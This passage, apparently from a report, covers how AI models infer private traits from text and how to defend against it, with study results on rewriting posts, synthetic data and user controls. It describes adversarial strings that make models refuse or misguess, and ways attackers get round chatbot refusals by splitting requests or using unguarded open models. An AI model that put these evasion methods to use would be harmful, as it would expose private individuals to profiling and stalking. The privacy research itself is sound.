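The 82 per cent may be less serious than it sounds, since anyone can guess that a 16-year-old is single. Templ and colleagues therefore propose counting only the people for whom an attacker's confidence in the right answer is much higher than the trait's frequency in the population. If 60 per cent of a population is married, an attacker who is 62 per cent sure that a married man is married has learned almost nothing from the data.

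*Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that privacy risk is concentrated in rare or unusual records, even when the average risk looks harmless. For example, the only patient in a district with a certain combination of illnesses is easier to recognise in the synthetic data than someone with a common cold.

### Collecting and keeping less data

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a given purpose. It is the surest way for a company to limit its own inferences. A supermarket that never links purchases to names can't work out which customers are pregnant, so it has no list of them for thieves to steal.

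The supermarket's restraint has no effect on the data that others hold. The customer's card company may still see where she shops, a search engine may hold her questions about morning sickness, and she may have posted a photograph from an antenatal class. Let *q* be the chance that any one source gives away a trait and *k* the number of sources. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least one gives it away is

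1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

With five sources and an invented chance of 30 per cent each, the combined chance is 83 per cent. If one company deletes all its data, that falls only to 76 per cent. Data minimisation would therefore have to be widespread to protect people from an attacker who can draw on many sources, although each company that practises it removes one target for theft.

Minimisation is also hard when the task requires the revealing information. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks ChatGPT to help her write to her manager for sick leave. She can't leave out that she is ill. The model could infer something about her health, her position at work and how she gets on with her manager from the request. A shorter message may reveal less, but people are bad at predicting which details will allow such inferences.

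People can minimise their own data by deleting old posts, but copies may survive elsewhere. Desai and colleagues note that deletion also doesn't remove the posts from models already trained on them.

### Rewriting revealing posts

Someone who wants to keep posting can try to remove the clues from the text. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, built software that does this before a person publishes anything:

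1. A language model guesses a private trait from the text and explains its reasoning step by step.
2. The software identifies the words that carried the most weight in a model's reading.
3. A language model rewrites the passages that the explanation and the list of words point to.
4. The software repeats the process on the new version.

The post about Doha might then mention "tea near a busy junction" instead of karak near the Industrial Area roundabout. A second defence keeps the wording and adds a string of text at the end that makes a model refuse to guess. The software finds this string by changing it at random and keeping the changes that make a refusal more likely.

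The table shows how often four models guessed traits correctly from invented comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting.

| Model making the guesses | No defence | Rewriting | Rewriting and added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 56.2% | 21.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 57.1% | 18.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 26.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 23.8% | Not tested |

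The near-zero figures overstate the protection the string offers. Finding it requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so Yan and colleagues used the string only against open models. An attacker who notices a strange string at the end of a post can delete it. Even one who doesn't could guess at random whenever the model refuses, which Yan and colleagues calculate would succeed about 14 per cent of the time.

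The results for rewriting are a better guide to what users could expect, though today's models may recover more from the remaining clues than GPT-4o did. The new method also doesn't always improve on earlier work. An older rewriting method did slightly better against GPT-4o in this test, at 25.7 per cent, but worse on SynthPAI, where it left 41.9 per cent of guesses correct, compared with 33.9 per cent for the new method.

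Some traits are much easier to hide than others. Rewriting cut Llama 2's accuracy in guessing location from 73.6 to 6.9 per cent, but its accuracy on income fell only from 51.3 to 41.3 per cent. A place name is easy to replace, while signs of someone's income can appear in remarks about rent, holidays, food and work. Accuracy on gender fell from 79.3 to 52.8 per cent, which is close to the best a defence can do, because random guessing between two likely answers would be right about half the time.

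Alibaba's Qwen2.5 often kept guessing despite the added string. For this model, the researchers looked for strings that led it to a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman, and reduced its accuracy from 57.5 to 10.3 per cent. This method creates a false profile, which could cause other problems if an employer or advertiser believed it.

Most people won't want software to rewrite everything they say. Khan and colleagues suggest using their profiling system, GraphProfiler, to find the few posts behind each guess and editing only those. In their deletion test on Reddit histories, removing the posts it cited prevented about 15 more correct guesses in every 100 than removing the same number of random posts. The remaining posts often still revealed the trait, so a user would have to keep checking and editing. Even if one system can no longer guess the trait, a better one might.

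### Refusals by AI models

AI companies can train their models to refuse requests that invade someone's privacy. This works best when the request is obviously invasive. For example, several chatbots refused to give journalists the home addresses of private individuals. A refusal may stop someone who acts on impulse and doesn't know another method.

Harmful requests for inferences are harder to recognise, because a question like "Where does the writer of this post probably live?" could come from a stalker, a historian or someone playing a guessing game. Yan and colleagues report that ordinary requests to guess a writer's traits don't trigger refusals, and Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to identify who wrote a text. A company could make its models refuse more often, but they would then also refuse to help a doctor work out an illness from a patient's description. A company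 also can't remove its models' ability to draw conclusions from weak clues without making them worse at almost everything else.

Attackers can also get round refusals by splitting the task into innocent-looking questions, such as which countries sell karak and when a school year ends, or by running an open model without safeguards. Refusals don't stop a retailer from profiling customers with its own software, because that involves no request for a chatbot to refuse. They also don't stop an assistant from accidentally revealing an illness when it books a hotel room with a fridge for medicine.

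### Rules on forbidden inferences

Gartner tells organisations to document where their AI systems should and should not infer, but its release gives no example of such a document. "Do not infer sensitive traits" would be too vague for a programmer to follow or an auditor to check. A usable rule for a shop might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Forbidden conclusions | Whether a customer is pregnant, ill or in debt |
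| Disguised versions | Labels that mean the same thing, such as "needs a pram by spring" |
| Data covered | Purchases, searches and conversations with the shop's assistant |
| Exceptions | Customers who have asked for pregnancy offers |
| Recipients | Only the team that sends those offers, never outside advertisers |
| Mistakes | Delete a forbidden inference within a day and record that it happened |
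| Responsibility | A named manager tests the software twice a year |

The record of mistakes would be particularly useful, because companies otherwise have little reason to write down that their software inferred something it shouldn't have.

A ban on inferring sensitive facts is hardest to enforce when the inference is disguised. A shop's software might sort customers into numbered groups and find that group 17 buys prams, without labelling anyone as pregnant. An auditor could ask volunteers whether they are pregnant and test whether membership of group 17 predicts their answers, but this means collecting the same sensitive information from some of the shop's customers.

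Such rules can prevent harm at companies that want to follow them, and in the EU they could help a company meet its existing legal duties. They have no effect on criminals or stalkers.

### Who can check an inference

Gartner also recommends that a person validate AI inferences before anyone acts on sensitive data. If the software marks a customer as probably pregnant, an employee could review the same purchases, but she would only be repeating the guess. She could look for proof, such as a medical record or a message to a friend, but if she found it, one more person would know about the pregnancy. Asking the customer would settle the matter, but it would also reveal that the shop had been guessing.

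Even without learning whether an inference is true, a reviewer can check whether the rules allow it, whether the evidence is strong enough for the decision, and whether the shop needs to know. If the software inferred an illness from a single purchase of foot cream, for example, the reviewer can reject the inference without finding out whether the customer is ill.

But people aren't especially good at judging such evidence. Khan and colleagues showed two members of their team guesses about social-media users, each with a set of the user's posts, and asked whether the posts supported the guess. The reviewers said yes 85 per cent of the time when the system had cited the posts as evidence, and 33 per cent of the time when the posts were chosen at random. They agreed 72 per cent of the time. Randomly chosen posts can contain real clues, so not every yes was a mistake, but a plausible guess seems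 to make weak evidence look stronger.

Human review also takes too long for routine profiling. At 30 seconds each, reviewing a million inferences would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. It is more realistic for a small number of serious decisions, such as refusing a loan or a job.

People can often check inferences about themselves without learning a new secret. Monteiro and colleagues studied how people react to doing so. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and built a tool that drew inferences from each person's chat history. Each participant chose six inferences that stood out, and the tool added six that it rated as highly sensitive. One inference was missing, which left 215 in the study.

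Participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for inferences that felt both intrusive and surprising. One woman was startled when the tool inferred that she might be socially isolated, because she hadn't realised her conversations could reveal it.

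Accuracy alone didn't make an inference acceptable. Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate but thought 23 of them were not worth the system knowing. Wrong inferences also caused discomfort. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant.

Comfort depended strongly on who would use the inference and why:

| Use of the inference | Average comfort (out of 5) |
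|---|---|
| The AI company improves future conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers choose which adverts to show | 2.58 |
| Outside apps take actions on the user's behalf | 2.34 |

The study can't separate the effect of the recipient on people's comfort from the effect of the purpose, because each question combined the two. People might object to adverts even if the AI company itself showed them. The participants were few, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and the researchers' tool made the inferences, which may differ from those ChatGPT's maker draws. Comfort still dropped enough to suggest that a company shouldn't treat consent to one use as consent to all. The drop also supports including recipients and exceptions in a rule on forbidden inferences, since people may welcome an inference in one setting but not in another.

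Monteiro and colleagues conclude that people need different controls at three points. When a system draws an inference, they should be able to see the messages behind it and accept or reject it. While the system keeps the inference, they should be able to correct it, restrict its use or let it expire. Before the system shares it with anyone else, they should be able to approve the particular recipient and purpose.

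These controls would deal with many mistakes that an outside reviewer can't detect. For example, a user who asked about acting only for a business course knows that she doesn't want to be an actor. But few people would want to approve every use of every inference, and Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that constant requests for approval could become an unmanageable burden. The controls also depend on a company being willing to show people what it has inferred about them, and a shop with a secret list of pregnant customers has little reason to do that.
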